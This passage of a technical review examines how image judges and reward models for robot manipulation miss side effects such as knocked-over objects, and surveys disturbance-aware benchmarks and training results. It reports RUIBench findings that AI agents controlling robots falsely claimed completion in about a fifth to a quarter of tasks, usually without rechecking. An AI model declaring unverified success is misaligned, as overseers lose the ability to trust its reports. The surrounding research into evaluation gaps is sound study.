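The average leaves out one source that contains only failures. Gemini 3 Flash did at least as well on the two start-and-end sources as it did on average, so the lack of intermediate frames didn't obviously hurt it. But the sources also differ in their robots, tasks and kinds of failure, and BridgeDataV2-Fail contributes only 100 attempts, so sampling error alone could move a score of 0.79 by about 0.08 in either direction.

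The failures in BridgeDataV2-Fail, which were made by altering or reversing recordings of successful runs, are not side effects either. Half of the 50 failures in the sample involve the wrong object, and the other half leave an object in the wrong state or place. When a robot moves the wrong object, something changes that the instruction didn't mention, as in a case of collateral damage. But the judge can give the right verdict without noticing that change, because it only has to see that the requested change is missing. With the mug and the glass, the requested change is there, so a judge that checks only for that change passes the run.

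One of the video sources, BotFails, uses a wider definition of failure. People deliberately introduced anomalies into kitchen-style tasks, and Navasardyan and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if any frame contained one. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.67 on BotFails and Gemma scored 0.75. Some anomalies might be side effects, but the success-or-failure label doesn't distinguish them from mistakes in the task.

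Guardian is a version of InternVL3-8B trained to detect robot failures, and its creators also released both start-and-end sources, BridgeDataV2-Fail and UR5-Fail. Training raised the score on BridgeDataV2-Fail from 0.56 to 0.85 and on UR5-Fail from 0.58 to 0.74. On the other 11 sources, Guardian averaged 0.60, while the original model averaged 0.64. All five specialized detectors that Navasardyan and colleagues compared with their base models scored lower on average after training, although the difference was tiny for two. A laboratory could probably train a two-image judge to recognize toppled glasses in similar scenes, but Guardian's results are a reason to doubt that the judge would also recognize a torn cable or a spoon on the floor.

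### Small evidence and the benefit of the doubt

The models did worst on REASSEMBLE, a collection of assembly tasks in which success can depend on whether a part has made contact or is fully in place. The average score was 0.52, and none of the 13 models exceeded 0.60 in the main comparison. Gemma reached only 0.61 in a later run with more deterministic settings. The models had video from three cameras for these tasks, so a lack of frames doesn't explain the low scores. Navasardyan and colleagues note that the evidence for whether a peg is in its hole may cover only a few dozen pixels in a view of the whole workspace. A crack in a cup or a bend in a hinge could be visible in an after-image but just as small.

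Navasardyan and colleagues also report that models tend to answer "success" when the evidence is ambiguous. In their abstract they call this bias systematic, but they base the claim on an informal inspection of a small share of errors, mostly in Gemma's written reasoning. They say in an appendix that none of the claims from that inspection has statistical support.

In one attempt to put food in a box, grapes seemed to be between the gripper's jaws from one camera angle, but the other two views showed them still on the table. Gemma received start and end images from all three cameras and answered "success." In another attempt, an apple fell from the gripper and never reached the bowl, but Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside it. Gemma often identified the point it was unsure about and then passed the attempt anyway. Its reasoning was longer on average when its answer was wrong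 (1,868 characters, compared with 1,464 when it was right), so short reasoning doesn't explain the errors.

One group of 30 staged attempts contains only failures. Gemini 3 Flash recognized 12 of them in the main comparison and 17 in the later run, so it mistook between 43% and 60% for successes. These errors fit the suggested bias, but the difference between the runs also shows how much one model's answers can vary. Some models have the opposite tendency. In another source with 30 failures and 30 successes, RoboFAC-7B, a specialized failure detector, answered "failure" for all of the failures and 28 of the successes.

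If a judge does treat success as the default, it may overlook side effects for two reasons. A faint crack or a slightly displaced object is ambiguous evidence, while the mug on the shelf is clear evidence for a pass, and the instruction doesn't cover such damage. This is an inference from the examples, because Navasardyan and colleagues measured only whether the task succeeded.

### Better verdicts from a smaller picture

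Navasardyan and colleagues improved their best judge by cropping some of its images. A model used four frames spanning the attempt to draw a rectangle around the region needed to determine whether the robot had succeeded. The program then cropped images from fixed cameras to this rectangle before the judge evaluated them, but left images from wrist cameras and other moving cameras whole.

With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, average balanced accuracy rose about 2.4 percentage points, from 0.773 to 0.797. The crop corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. The largest gain, nearly 11 points, came in a set of simulated scenes. The score rose by 2.9 points on UR5-Fail but fell by 4.0 on BridgeDataV2-Fail, the source with one image from before and one from after. Only five verdicts were corrected there and nine made wrong, too few to show that cropping harms two-image judges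 in general.

Blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well as cutting it away. With Gemma as the judge, the average in this comparison was 0.768 for the full image, 0.784 with the surroundings blacked out and 0.787 with the crop. Enlarging the crop to the original image size gave only 0.774. Most of the benefit seems to come from removing the surroundings, not from making the important objects larger.

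The same surroundings may contain the only evidence of damage. If the robot has to put a mug on a shelf, the rectangle used to judge the outcome is around the shelf and leaves out the glass lying on the table. In effect, cropping moves a change that was visible in the full image off-frame.

This conclusion is an inference from how the method works, because Navasardyan and colleagues didn't measure side effects. The rectangle might include the glass by chance, and a model asked to find every possible accident might draw a much larger rectangle. Still, a team that chooses its judge by accuracy on the requested task could adopt the crop because it raised the benchmark score, without measuring what the judge now misses on the rest of the table.

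### What a final image leaves out

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared what robot-controlling agents claimed with what had happened in a simulator. It tested two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on 30 tasks. Each agent had to decide for itself when it had finished. A separate program checked the recorded movements to see whether the agent had succeeded, and the agent never received this result.

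Claude Code's completion claims were false 26.0% of the time, and Codex's were false 21.8% of the time. For 23 of the 30 tasks, Bai and colleagues gave the final images that the agent had already received to a judge with no memory of the attempt. The judge recognized the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge used the same model as the agent.

The evidence was therefore often in the images, and the model could interpret it, but the agent still declared success. It usually did so without looking again (69.7% of cases for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex). This supports the distinction between failing to perceive a change and failing to use it. Asking the model a new question about the final state can recover some of the missed evidence, at least when the failure concerns the requested task.

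The fresh judge still missed 29.8% of Claude Code's false claims and 19.1% of Codex's. These rates cover only failed attempts, so they don't show how often the judge would reject a genuine success. They also come from final images alone, while a two-image judge can compare the final image with the starting state. Image resolution limits both kinds of judge. In a T-shirt-folding task, a 2 cm error covered only about eight pixels in the main camera's image.

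For some of the 30 tasks, even a perfect final image would not show whether the robot followed the rules. In one, the robot must carry three toy ducklings across a road only while a traffic light is green. The ducklings end up on the far side whether or not the robot obeyed the light. In Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, every move must be legal, but the finished stack looks the same after an illegal move. Another task requires the robot to find a coin under one of four shells by lifting only one, and a robot could lift a second shell and put it back. Adding an image from before the attempt does not help in these cases, because a correct run and a faulty one can start and end the same way.

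In another task, Dolls' Names, the robot succeeds only if it puts the doll named in a video to bed without moving any other doll. A judge can see whether another doll has moved by comparing images from before and after, but not from the final image alone unless it knows where that doll started. This is close to the missing test with the mug and the glass, except that the definition of success already specifies which side effect to check for. Bai and colleagues' overall detection rates combine many kinds of failure, so they can't be used to estimate how often a judge would catch a moved doll. Testing a two-image judge on that condition alone, once with the rule in its prompt and once without, would measure how much detection depends on the prompt and how much on the model's ability to see the change.

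## Human graders compared with reward models

A person who watches a robot put a mug on a shelf may mark the robot down for hitting a glass on the way, even if nobody mentioned the glass. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three reward models with human grades of real-robot runs. They concluded that the models reward behaviour that people would reject, including unsafe contact. They argue that robotics groups should collect and publish more recordings of bad behaviour. All three models were given frames from throughout each run, so none was a two-image judge.

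### What the graders recorded

The grades come from a network of evaluators at seven universities, which Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues describe in *RoboArena* (2025). An evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs two policies in turn from closely matched starting conditions, without knowing which policies they are. The evaluator then scores each run from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice in writing. Evaluators also scored the other five policies in the pool on the same tasks, for a total of 4,284 runs.

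The score is proportional to the maximum progress the robot makes on the task. Read literally, this rule gives 100 to a robot that shelves the mug even if it knocks over the glass. An evaluator who dislikes the damage can still choose the other run. In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's choice didn't match the scores, which were either tied or favored the other run. Atreya and colleagues print seven examples with tied scores. The evaluators gave reasons such as speed, hesitation, repeated attempts and a more natural place to put an object, but none mentioned damage to another object.

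Tian and colleagues describe their reference as pairwise human comparisons, but their formula takes the human ranking from the scores. Damage therefore affects the ranking only if an evaluator lowered the score because of it, and a lower score doesn't show whether the cause was damage, a weak grasp or an unfinished task.

### Three models and one measure

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a small set of demonstrations. For the comparison, Tian and colleagues trained their own version on Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of expert robot runs. Their version learns to give frame t of an expert run with T frames a reward of t/T, so the fifth of ten frames should get 0.5. It also learns to give a reward of 0 to runs that a program has spoiled, for example by shuffling the frames.

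The second model, GVL, prompts a vision-language model, in this case GPT-5, to score each frame of a run from 0 to 100. GVL shuffles the frames because *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reported that scores for frames in their original order followed only a few steadily rising lines. Tian and colleagues' prompt also includes the first frame, with a fixed reward of 0, and tells the model to evaluate every other frame independently.

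This makes GVL the closest of the three to a two-image judge, but GPT-5 still sees all the frames in one query, which may matter a lot. In the GVL paper, when a model scored frames one by one on a set of robot videos, the average correlation between the scores and the frames' true order was −0.08, compared with 0.74 for GVL.

The third model is Robo-Dopamine, which scores the change between two moments in hops. Tian and colleagues used it without adapting it to each task. They gave it three camera views and a goal image, which was the last frame of a successful run excluded from the test.

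To compare a model with the graders, they added up its rewards for all the frames of a run. They then took every pair of runs of the same task with different human scores and checked whether the model's totals put the two runs in the same order. Suppose three robots try to shelve the mug, with these results:

| Run | Human score | Model's total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 7.1 |
| B | 60 | 7.8 |
| C | 20 | 3.0 |

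The model ranks A and B above C, as the human does, but it reverses A and B. It gets two of three pairs right, an agreement of 0.67, where guessing would average 0.5. Results for a group of tasks count every pair equally, so tasks with more runs can have more weight. A task with six runs can contribute 15 pairs, and a task with two runs only one.

Now suppose B also put the mug on the shelf but knocked over the glass, and the evaluator gave it 100 for completing the task. A and B are then tied, so the measure excludes their pair. The model's agreement rises to 1.0, although it still gives the run with the toppled glass the highest total. The measure is therefore least informative when a run succeeds but causes collateral damage.

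The agreement figures also cannot show that a reward model scores runs too high, because adding the same amount to every run's total would leave the order unchanged. They can support the claim that reward models rank runs badly, but the claim that these models over-reward bad behaviour depends on individual videos.

### From picking up objects to using tools

The test covered 723 tasks with two to six runs each. On the 427 pick-and-place tasks, the three models' agreement with the human ranking was between 0.72 and 0.77. Agreement was in the low to mid 0.6 range for turning objects to a new position and for pouring. On the 47 tool-use tasks, such as wiping a whiteboard, it was between 0.52 and 0.62, so the weakest model was barely better than chance.

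Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that the quality of a tool-use run depends more on fine details and unstated constraints. But the runs may also have been harder to rank, since Atreya and colleagues found that policies often froze or made only partial movements in tasks with tools. If most runs of a task score between 0 and 20, the human ranking depends on small differences in progress, and agreement could fall even for a judge that noticed every accident.

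The scoring method could also lower agreement. When rewards are added up across frames, a slow run can get a higher total than a quick one because it has more frames. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Robometer* by ranking runs by their final reward. They scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. In scenes new to the models, Robo-Dopamine scored 0.45, GVL 0.19 and ReWiND 0.01. If there were no ties, the three models ordered nearly three quarters, about 60% and about half of the pairs correctly, respectively.

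These figures aren't directly comparable with Tian and colleagues', because the Robometer team used GPT-5 mini for GVL, gave Robo-Dopamine no goal image and trained ReWiND on different data. Still, they suggest that adding up rewards isn't the only reason for the errors.

Scoring each run separately may be another cause of the disagreement with RoboArena's graders. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that models matched human rankings better when they compared two candidates directly. In the training labels they collected, separate scores and direct comparisons put about 20% of pairs in opposite orders. Some of the disagreement could therefore disappear if the same models saw both runs together.

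In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) compared models with RoboArena's scores without ranking any runs. They converted the scores to five levels and asked each model which level the robot had reached by the end of the video. GPT-5 was wrong by an average of 1.03 levels, GPT-5 mini by 0.86, and the best model they trained by 0.77. These averages ignore the direction of the error, so they don't show whether the models tended to score too high either.

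### The lid and the nuts

The clearest example of a missed collision comes from Tian and colleagues' own hardware, not from RoboArena. A robot was instructed to lift a lid with two hands and put it carefully on the table without colliding with the bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave the run high rewards, which kept rising during the collision.

This instruction explicitly ruled out the accident, unlike the one about the mug, and GVL was also prompted about unsafe behaviour. The collision was visible in the video, so missing frames can't explain the error. Tian and colleagues attribute it to the models giving too much weight to signs of progress, such as the hands reaching the lid and the lid approaching the table.

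A two-image judge would miss those movements, but the after-image would show the lid on the table, which is also a sign of progress. Whether the judge could detect the accident depends on what happened to the bowl. A brief knock might leave no trace in the after-image. Elsewhere in the paper, Tian and colleagues mention the bowl toppling, which would probably be visible.

In the second example, the robot was instructed to pour nuts from a red cup onto a plate, and some landed outside the plate. According to the main text, the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising as the nuts spilled. According to a figure caption, the rewards from all three models rose, so it is unclear whether Robo-Dopamine's did. A before-after pair would probably also show the spilled nuts. But the robot was supposed to move those nuts, so the spill is partly a failure of the task, unlike a toppled glass next to a correctly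 placed mug.

Tian and colleagues consider the objection that reward models lack information such as sound and force. They answer that people judge these runs accurately without sensing force or touch. Their answer is convincing for the lid and the nuts, where the mistake is visible on camera. It is less convincing for RoboArena as a whole, because its evaluators set up the scene and ran the robot. They could have looked at the floor or heard something break, so off-frame changes may account for some of the disagreement.

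### Whether the models have seen too few bad runs

Tian and colleagues blame the training data. Most robot datasets exist to teach policies by imitation, so their makers keep expert runs and discard failures. According to the paper, each of the three models relies on a poor substitute. ReWiND learns from artificially spoiled runs, which don't contain the mistakes that robots make when they act on their own. GVL depends on GPT-5's general training, and Robo-Dopamine's labels track how close the robot is to the goal. Tian and colleagues accept that vision-language models are trained on web data that includes accidents, but argue that this can't replace robot behaviour that people have judged.

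The Robometer experiments support part of this explanation. Adding failed runs to the training data raised Kendall's tau from 0.54 to 0.64 in new scenes. Training the model to compare pairs of runs as well as estimate progress had a larger effect, raising tau from 0.31 to 0.54 before failed runs were added. In a smaller experiment in simulation, adding failed runs raised tau from 0.74 to 0.92, but it also more than doubled the number of training runs, so some of the gain may have come from the extra data.

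Lee and colleagues found that the variety of failures matters too. They trained one model on RoboArena's runs, which include real failures, and on successful runs from Open X-Embodiment. Its average error on their full benchmark was 1.45 levels. A second model, trained with artificial failures added, had an average error of 0.85. They made these failures by pairing a successful video with an instruction it didn't fulfil or by cutting the video short. The comparison favours the second model, because the benchmark's failures outside RoboArena were made in the same two ways. On the RoboArena part, the two models' errors were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.81.

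Neither method adds damage to a recording. A video of a robot neatly shelving a mug becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to "wash the mug", but the robot still knocks nothing over. A model could train on thousands of these failures and get better at recognizing the wrong task without learning anything about collateral damage.

### Failure examples in the prompt

To test their explanation, Tian and colleagues added examples of bad behaviour to GVL's prompt without retraining GPT-5. First, they used a language model to summarize the evaluators' comments on a task into a written list of common failures, such as grasping the right object but not letting go of it. Then they added images from real runs with these failures, and finally a reward for each moment of a bad run.

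RoboArena has only one score per run, so the researchers had to produce the frame-by-frame rewards. They had GVL score two runs of the same task ten times and kept a set of rewards whose totals matched the evaluator's preference. They used the rewards from the less-preferred run as the example.

The text descriptions led to little or no improvement. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing objects, where failures tend to be obvious. Videos weren't enough for tool use, but adding reward labels improved accuracy by about 10% on tool use and pouring. In one run, the robot dropped a wiper, and GVL lowered its reward sharply at that moment only when the prompt included a labelled example. The paper doesn't make clear whether the percentages are absolute or relative. A 10% improvement would raise an agreement of 0.60 to 0.70 if absolute or 0.66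 if relative, and both would leave many pairs in the wrong order.

The test has other weaknesses. The examples came from the same tasks as the runs that GVL had to judge. Tian and colleagues held out the successful run that supplied Robo-Dopamine's goal image, but they don't say they did the same for the failure examples. If an example run also appeared in a test pair, the result would overstate the benefit. They also don't report a version with examples of good runs in the same format, so part of the gain may come from seeing the task performed at all. The largest improvements were in two of the smaller groups, tool use (47 tasks) and pouring (30 tasks).

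For a two-image judge, the equivalent would be a labelled before-after pair in which the mug reaches the shelf but the glass falls over. Tian and colleagues didn't test such a pair. It might help the judge penalize a toppled glass, but not a broken latch.

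## How much disturbance success scores leave out

A simulator records the position of every object throughout a run, so its data can show whether the robot disturbed something, which a human grader's score cannot. A program can use this data to score the same run twice, once for whether the robot completed the task and once for whether it did so without disturbing anything else.

For each run, let G be 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and let C be 1 if the program counts a disturbance and 0 if it doesn't. Averaged over many runs,

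success rate = average of G

hard success rate = average of G × (1 − C)

gap between them = average of G × C

The gap is the share of runs in which the robot completes the task but also disturbs something. A judge that is always right about the target object and ignores everything else would return G, so it would pass all of these runs. Suppose 60 out of 100 runs end with the mug on the shelf, and in 20 of those the robot also knocks over the glass. The success rate is 0.60, the hard success rate is 0.40, and the judge passes 20 damaging runs. A judge that is just as reliable about the mug but sometimes detects the fallen glass would pass fewer, so the gap is an upper bound on the share of damaging runs it can pass. The bound doesn't hold for a judge that makes mistakes about the mug, because it might also pass a run in which the robot dropped the mug and broke the glass.

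The bound covers only what the program counts as a disturbance, and benchmarks define disturbance very differently. The experiments below did not use an image judge. They show how many disturbances a two-image judge would have to detect, but they don't test whether it would detect them.

### Dropped objects in household tasks

BEHAVIOR-1K is a collection of about 1,000 simulated household tasks. Each task has a file that lists the relevant objects, their initial states and a set of sub-goals, such as a jar being inside a cabinet. According to Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard*, a 2025 competition based on these tasks ranked policies by Q-score, the share of sub-goals that a robot completed. The organizers also measured time, distance travelled and hand movement, but not disturbance. The 2026 competition still ranks policies by task success with partial credit.

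Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, object that Q depends only on the final states of the target objects. (VLAs are vision-language-action models, policies that turn camera images and an instruction into movements.) A robot that drops the chopping board on the floor while slicing vegetables loses nothing. They propose two stricter scores. For a task with N sub-goals and M support objects, which the robot interacts with but isn't asked to change,

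Q = (sum of all g) / N

sQ = (sum of all g × p × h) / N

seQ = (sum of all g × p × h + sum of all s) / (N + M)

Each variable is 1 or 0. Each sub-goal has one g, one p and one h, and each support object has one s.

- g is 1 if the robot has met the sub-goal by the end of the run.
- p is 0 if an object that should stay upright, such as a mug or a kettle, ends up tilted by more than 30° from its original orientation.
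- h is 0 if the robot drops or mishandles a critical object, a category that includes electrical devices, plates, full containers and cooked food.
- s is 0 if the robot makes a support object fall, creates another hazard with it, or moves it by more than 10 cm.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to put three appliances in a kitchen cabinet and close it. The robot gets all three inside but drops one, a mixer, along the way and leaves the cabinet open. It meets three of the four sub-goals, so Q is 3/4 = 0.75. The dropped mixer doesn't count towards sQ, which is 2/4 = 0.50.

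In another example, a robot packs a lunch box. Three items are in the box and the fridge is closed, so four of six sub-goals are met. The robot handled these objects safely, so Q and sQ are both 4/6 ≈ 0.67. But it dropped the chopping board, one of two support objects. The other, the box, stayed in place, so seQ is (4 + 1)/(6 + 2) ≈ 0.63.

The change from 0.67 to 0.63 understates the penalty for dropping the board. Support objects start out in place, so each one adds a point that the robot did nothing to earn. If the board had stayed in place, seQ would have been 6/8 = 0.75, so dropping it lowered the score by 0.125. The paper's average scores for this task fit three support objects, not two. With three, the same run would score (4 + 2)/9 = 0.67, which equals Q, so dropping the board would seem to carry no penalty. A fairer comparison is with seQ-Oracle, which Rasouli and colleagues calculate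 as if the robot had left every support object undisturbed.

They reran the top two policies from the 2025 competition, RLC and Comet, on 20 moderately difficult tasks.

| Average over 20 tasks | RLC | Comet |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.256 | 0.192 |
| sQ | 0.239 | 0.173 |
| seQ-Oracle | 0.395 | 0.338 |
| seQ | 0.356 | 0.304 |
| Target violations per run | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Support-object violations per run | 0.35 | 0.31 |

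Each policy averaged about 0.9 violations per run, counting both kinds. Violations involving target objects lowered the average score by less than 0.02, but both policies met few sub-goals, and sQ can only deduct credit the robot has earned. In the bacon-cooking task, Comet averaged 4.8 target violations per run, yet its Q and sQ were both 0.057.

Disturbed support objects lower each policy's seQ score to about a tenth below its seQ-Oracle score. The true effect may be slightly smaller, because RLC's seQ is also below its seQ-Oracle in five tasks for which the paper lists no support-object violations.

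The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the kitchen task, RLC's score fell from 0.275 to 0.175 and Comet's from 0.200 to 0.050. Comet met eight of 40 sub-goals over ten runs, but only two of them without a violation. In the vegetable-sorting task, both policies averaged 1.9 support-object violations per run and no target violations, so a judge that looked only at the vegetables would have had no reason to lower the score.

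Small differences between the policies mean little. When Rasouli and colleagues repeated RLC's competition runs, the scores for three tasks differed from the published ones by more than 27%.

Two images could reveal some of these violations. The after-image would show a chopping board on the floor or a tilted mug if the camera's view included it. But once the mixer is in the cabinet, an after-image can't show that the robot dropped it earlier unless the fall left a visible mark.

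### Collisions in successful runs

Partial credit makes it hard to say how many successful runs involve a disturbance. Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, measured this directly with 80 tasks in four simulated rooms. They ran three policies 20 times per task in clean scenes, which contain only furniture and the objects needed for the task, and 20 times in cluttered scenes, which add 6 to 15 objects. They placed the extra objects in the space the arm moves through in a demonstration, so the policies had to steer around them.

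A run counts as a collision if a non-target object moves by more than 1 cm or turns by more than 0.1 radians (about 6°). It also counts if the robot presses on fixed furniture with a sustained force of more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. The last column below is the gap divided by the success rate.

| Policy and scene | Success rate | Hard success rate | Gap | Successes with a collision |
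|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, clean | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 6% |
| π0, clean | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 7% |
| π0.5, clean | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 6% |
| X-VLA, cluttered | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 30% |
| π0, cluttered | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 30% |
| π0.5, cluttered | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 21% |

A judge that assessed the target object perfectly but checked nothing else would therefore miss a collision in about one of every 15 successes in clean scenes, and in between a fifth and a third of successes in cluttered ones. The worst results came from the larger of two kitchens, which has a refrigerator and deep cabinets. With clutter, X-VLA and π0.5 both succeeded in 65% of runs there, but their hard success rates were only 33% and 39%. Success rate alone makes the two policies look equally good and doesn't show that half of X-VLA's successes included a collision.

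When Li and colleagues added six extra objects to clean scenes, the hard success rate fell by 0.16 for π0.5 and 0.21 for X-VLA. Adding more objects changed the rate little.

The kind of collision affects what a two-image judge could notice. In clean scenes, the policies pushed too hard on furniture in 7% to 12% of runs and moved a non-target object in only 3%. A hard push against a cabinet may not show in either image. In cluttered scenes, the furniture figures hardly changed, but the policies moved a non-target object in 27% to 37% of runs. An after-image could show that an object had moved, although a shift just over the 1 cm threshold would be hard to see.

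Collisions were even more common in failed runs. In cluttered scenes, π0.5 had a collision in 21% of its successes and 49% of its failures, compared with 30% and 58% for π0 and 30% and 45% for X-VLA. By Shapira and colleagues' condition, training with a judge that rewards only success would therefore make collisions less common. With the formula and the β of 0.5 used earlier, π0.5's collisions would fall from 32% of runs to 23%. But successful runs with a collision, which a target-only judge passes, would rise from 13% to 20% of all runs. These projections are calculated from Li and colleagues' averages, not measured in training.

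Robots can still hit things even when they learn from demonstrations that steer around obstacles. Li and colleagues generated all their demonstrations with software that plans paths around obstacles, then trained versions of π0.5 on different selections and tested them on 12 tasks. In cluttered scenes, the version trained only on cluttered demonstrations had the highest hard success rate, 0.383, compared with 0.158 for the version trained only on clean ones. Both versions had a collision in about a third of their successes, so training on clutter mostly helped the robot succeed more often, rather than avoid collisions when it succeeded.

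### When every touch counts

The gap is much larger if a benchmark counts every contact. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) created 6,000 simulated scenes with 1 to 12 distractors (objects unrelated to the task) and counted any contact with a distractor as a collision. They report hard success rates only for these cluttered scenes.

| Policy | Success rate | Hard success rate | Successes with a collision |
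|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0.240 | 0.084 | 65% |
| π0 | 0.470 | 0.093 | 80% |
| CogACT | 0.480 | 0.102 | 79% |

π0's success rate in clutter is 0.47, the same as in RoboPRO, but its hard success rate is 0.093, compared with 0.33 in RoboPRO. The stricter rule probably explains part of this difference, but the robots, scenes and tasks also differ, so the comparison can't show how much.

Rasouli, Alban and colleagues also tested π0 on a real robot arm, in 216 arrangements with up to 16 distractors. Its success rate was 0.47 and its hard success rate was 0.33. After further training on recordings with distractors, these rose to 0.65 and 0.48, and the share of runs with a collision fell from 38% to 27%. The gap between the two success rates grew slightly, from 0.14 to 0.17, though with so few runs this could be due to chance. But a judge that checks only the target object can pass more runs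 with collisions even when the robot collides less often overall, because the robot succeeds more often.

### Earlier measures of disturbance

Robotics researchers have known about this gap for years. In *ManipulaTHOR*, Ehsani, Han and colleagues (2021) had a simulated robot carry objects to set locations in kitchens. They reported a "success rate without disturbance", which doesn't count successes in which the robot collides with or moves other objects. With kinds of object the robot had trained on, the success rate was 68.7%, but 39.4% without disturbance. With new kinds, the rates were 62.1% and 32.7%. About 43% of the successes with familiar kinds of object and 47% of those with new kinds therefore involved a disturbance.

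Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, then improved the robot's neural network and trained it for longer, at first with a reward that still ignored disturbance. Success with new kinds of object rose to 82.7%, but success without disturbance reached only 35.5%. It would have reached about 44% if the share of successes without disturbance had stayed the same. Most of the improvement came from runs in which the robot disturbed something. In one run that counted as a success, the robot moved a pot from the stove to the dining table, but also knocked a toaster and a coffee maker off the counter and pushed the coffee maker across the kitchen.

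Ni and colleagues also point out that a popular navigation score, which weights success by path length, may encourage collisions by rewarding shortcuts. They then added a disturbance penalty to the training reward.

Benchmarks for tidying rooms had a stricter approach. In the simulator used by *ManipulaTHOR*, called AI2-THOR, a task described in *Rearrangement* (2020) counts as unsuccessful if the robot changes an object that should have stayed as it was. Weihs, Deitke and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Room Rearrangement*, turned this into a score with partial credit. In their task, a robot sees a room, a program changes some of the objects, and the robot has to restore them. The strict score is

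0, if any object that started in the right state ends up in the wrong one

1 − (objects wrong at the end) / (objects wrong at the start), otherwise

Suppose five objects are out of place and the robot returns four of them. Its strict score is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. If it also knocks over a lamp that was in the right place, its score drops to 0. *SplatR* (2024) includes both this score and a version without the penalty, so the strict score was still in use three years later.

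*BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021), the predecessor of BEHAVIOR-1K, also measured disturbance. It reported "kinematic disarrangement" alongside the success score, but treated it as a measure of efficiency. Kinematic disarrangement isn't among the secondary measures that Stanford lists for the 2025 competition.

### Harmless contact and missing objects

One objection to these gaps is that they include contacts nobody would mind. A robot picking something up from a bed may touch the mattress, and in a crowded cupboard it may have to push one object aside to reach another. Some *ManipulaTHOR* tasks require this. In one, the robot must move a bowl to reach a tomato. *ManipulaTHOR*'s success rate without disturbance would count that move as a fault, but under this report's definition it isn't a side effect, because the task requires it.

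Rasouli, Wu and colleagues accept this objection and count consequences rather than contacts, although *Distracted Robot*, which has the same lead author, counted every contact. Under seQ, a robot is penalized for dropping the chopping board or pushing it more than 10 cm, but not for touching it. Counting consequences also includes harm that a collision detector would miss, such as a plate slipping from the gripper. Li and colleagues make a similar argument for RoboPRO's thresholds, since a contact count treats a cup that moves 2 mm the same as one that lands on the floor.

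Ni and colleagues had earlier allowed necessary contact in another way. They compared the positions of objects only at the start and end of a run, so a robot could move a bowl aside and put it back without this counting as a disturbance. This measure is the closest to what a two-image judge could see. A judge with a perfect view of the whole room at both moments would have the evidence for every disturbance they counted. The 47-point gap in their results therefore came from looking only at the target, not from looking only at the start and end.

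Distance thresholds also cause errors, because distance is a poor guide to harm. A robot could push a wine glass 9 cm, to the edge of a table, without a violation under seQ, while RoboPRO would count a collision if the robot moved a stapler just over 1 cm. Neither rule accounts for how much people would mind the change.

A more serious limit of the reply is that Rasouli and colleagues check only objects in the task's definition. They did this partly to keep the calculation simple and partly because an object outside the definition could be harder for the robot to take into account. But many of the objects that an instruction doesn't mention are missing from the definition too. If the definition for the invented example listed only the mug, the shelf and the table, the robot would get full marks on Q, sQ and seQ, despite the changes to the glass, the spoon and the latch. Someone could add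 all three to the list, but would then have to think of everything a robot might damage, which is the problem Amodei and colleagues describe.

RoboPRO doesn't depend on such a list for movable objects, so it would count both the glass and the spoon, even though the spoon is outside the camera's view. It would also count a collision if the robot pressed on the cabinet with more than 10 newtons, but the record would be the same whether or not the latch broke. Weihs and colleagues' simulator does store whether each object is broken, and their strict score always treats a broken object as being in the wrong state, even if it hasn't moved. This works only for kinds of breakage programmed into the simulator.

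## What policies learn from visual rewards

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of training on an image judge, which the disturbance counts above don't measure. They trained robot policies in simulation on the scores of two existing reward models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B. The reward models received only camera frames and an instruction, while the simulator recorded which objects the robot had moved. Training made the policies better at the requested task but also more likely to carry out the requested action on the wrong object.

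### Training a robot to open a drawer

In the main task, a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

After learning from demonstrations, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. Each training run then used 5,040 new attempts. After each attempt, Robometer received the instruction and eight evenly spaced frames, from first to last, and its estimated probability of success became the reward. A two-image judge would receive only the first and last frames.

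Luo and colleagues repeated the training with three other rewards. The first was RoboReward-8B's score. The second was Robometer's published training recipe, which penalizes every step, rewards estimated progress and stops counting once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. The third was a control that used the simulator's own completion signal, which is the final opening of the middle drawer divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. A two-image judge that measured the middle drawer perfectly and ignored everything else would return the same number.

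The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points, measured over 512 test attempts per policy. The 95% intervals extend about 3 to 5 points either way.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer opened, any outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
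| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

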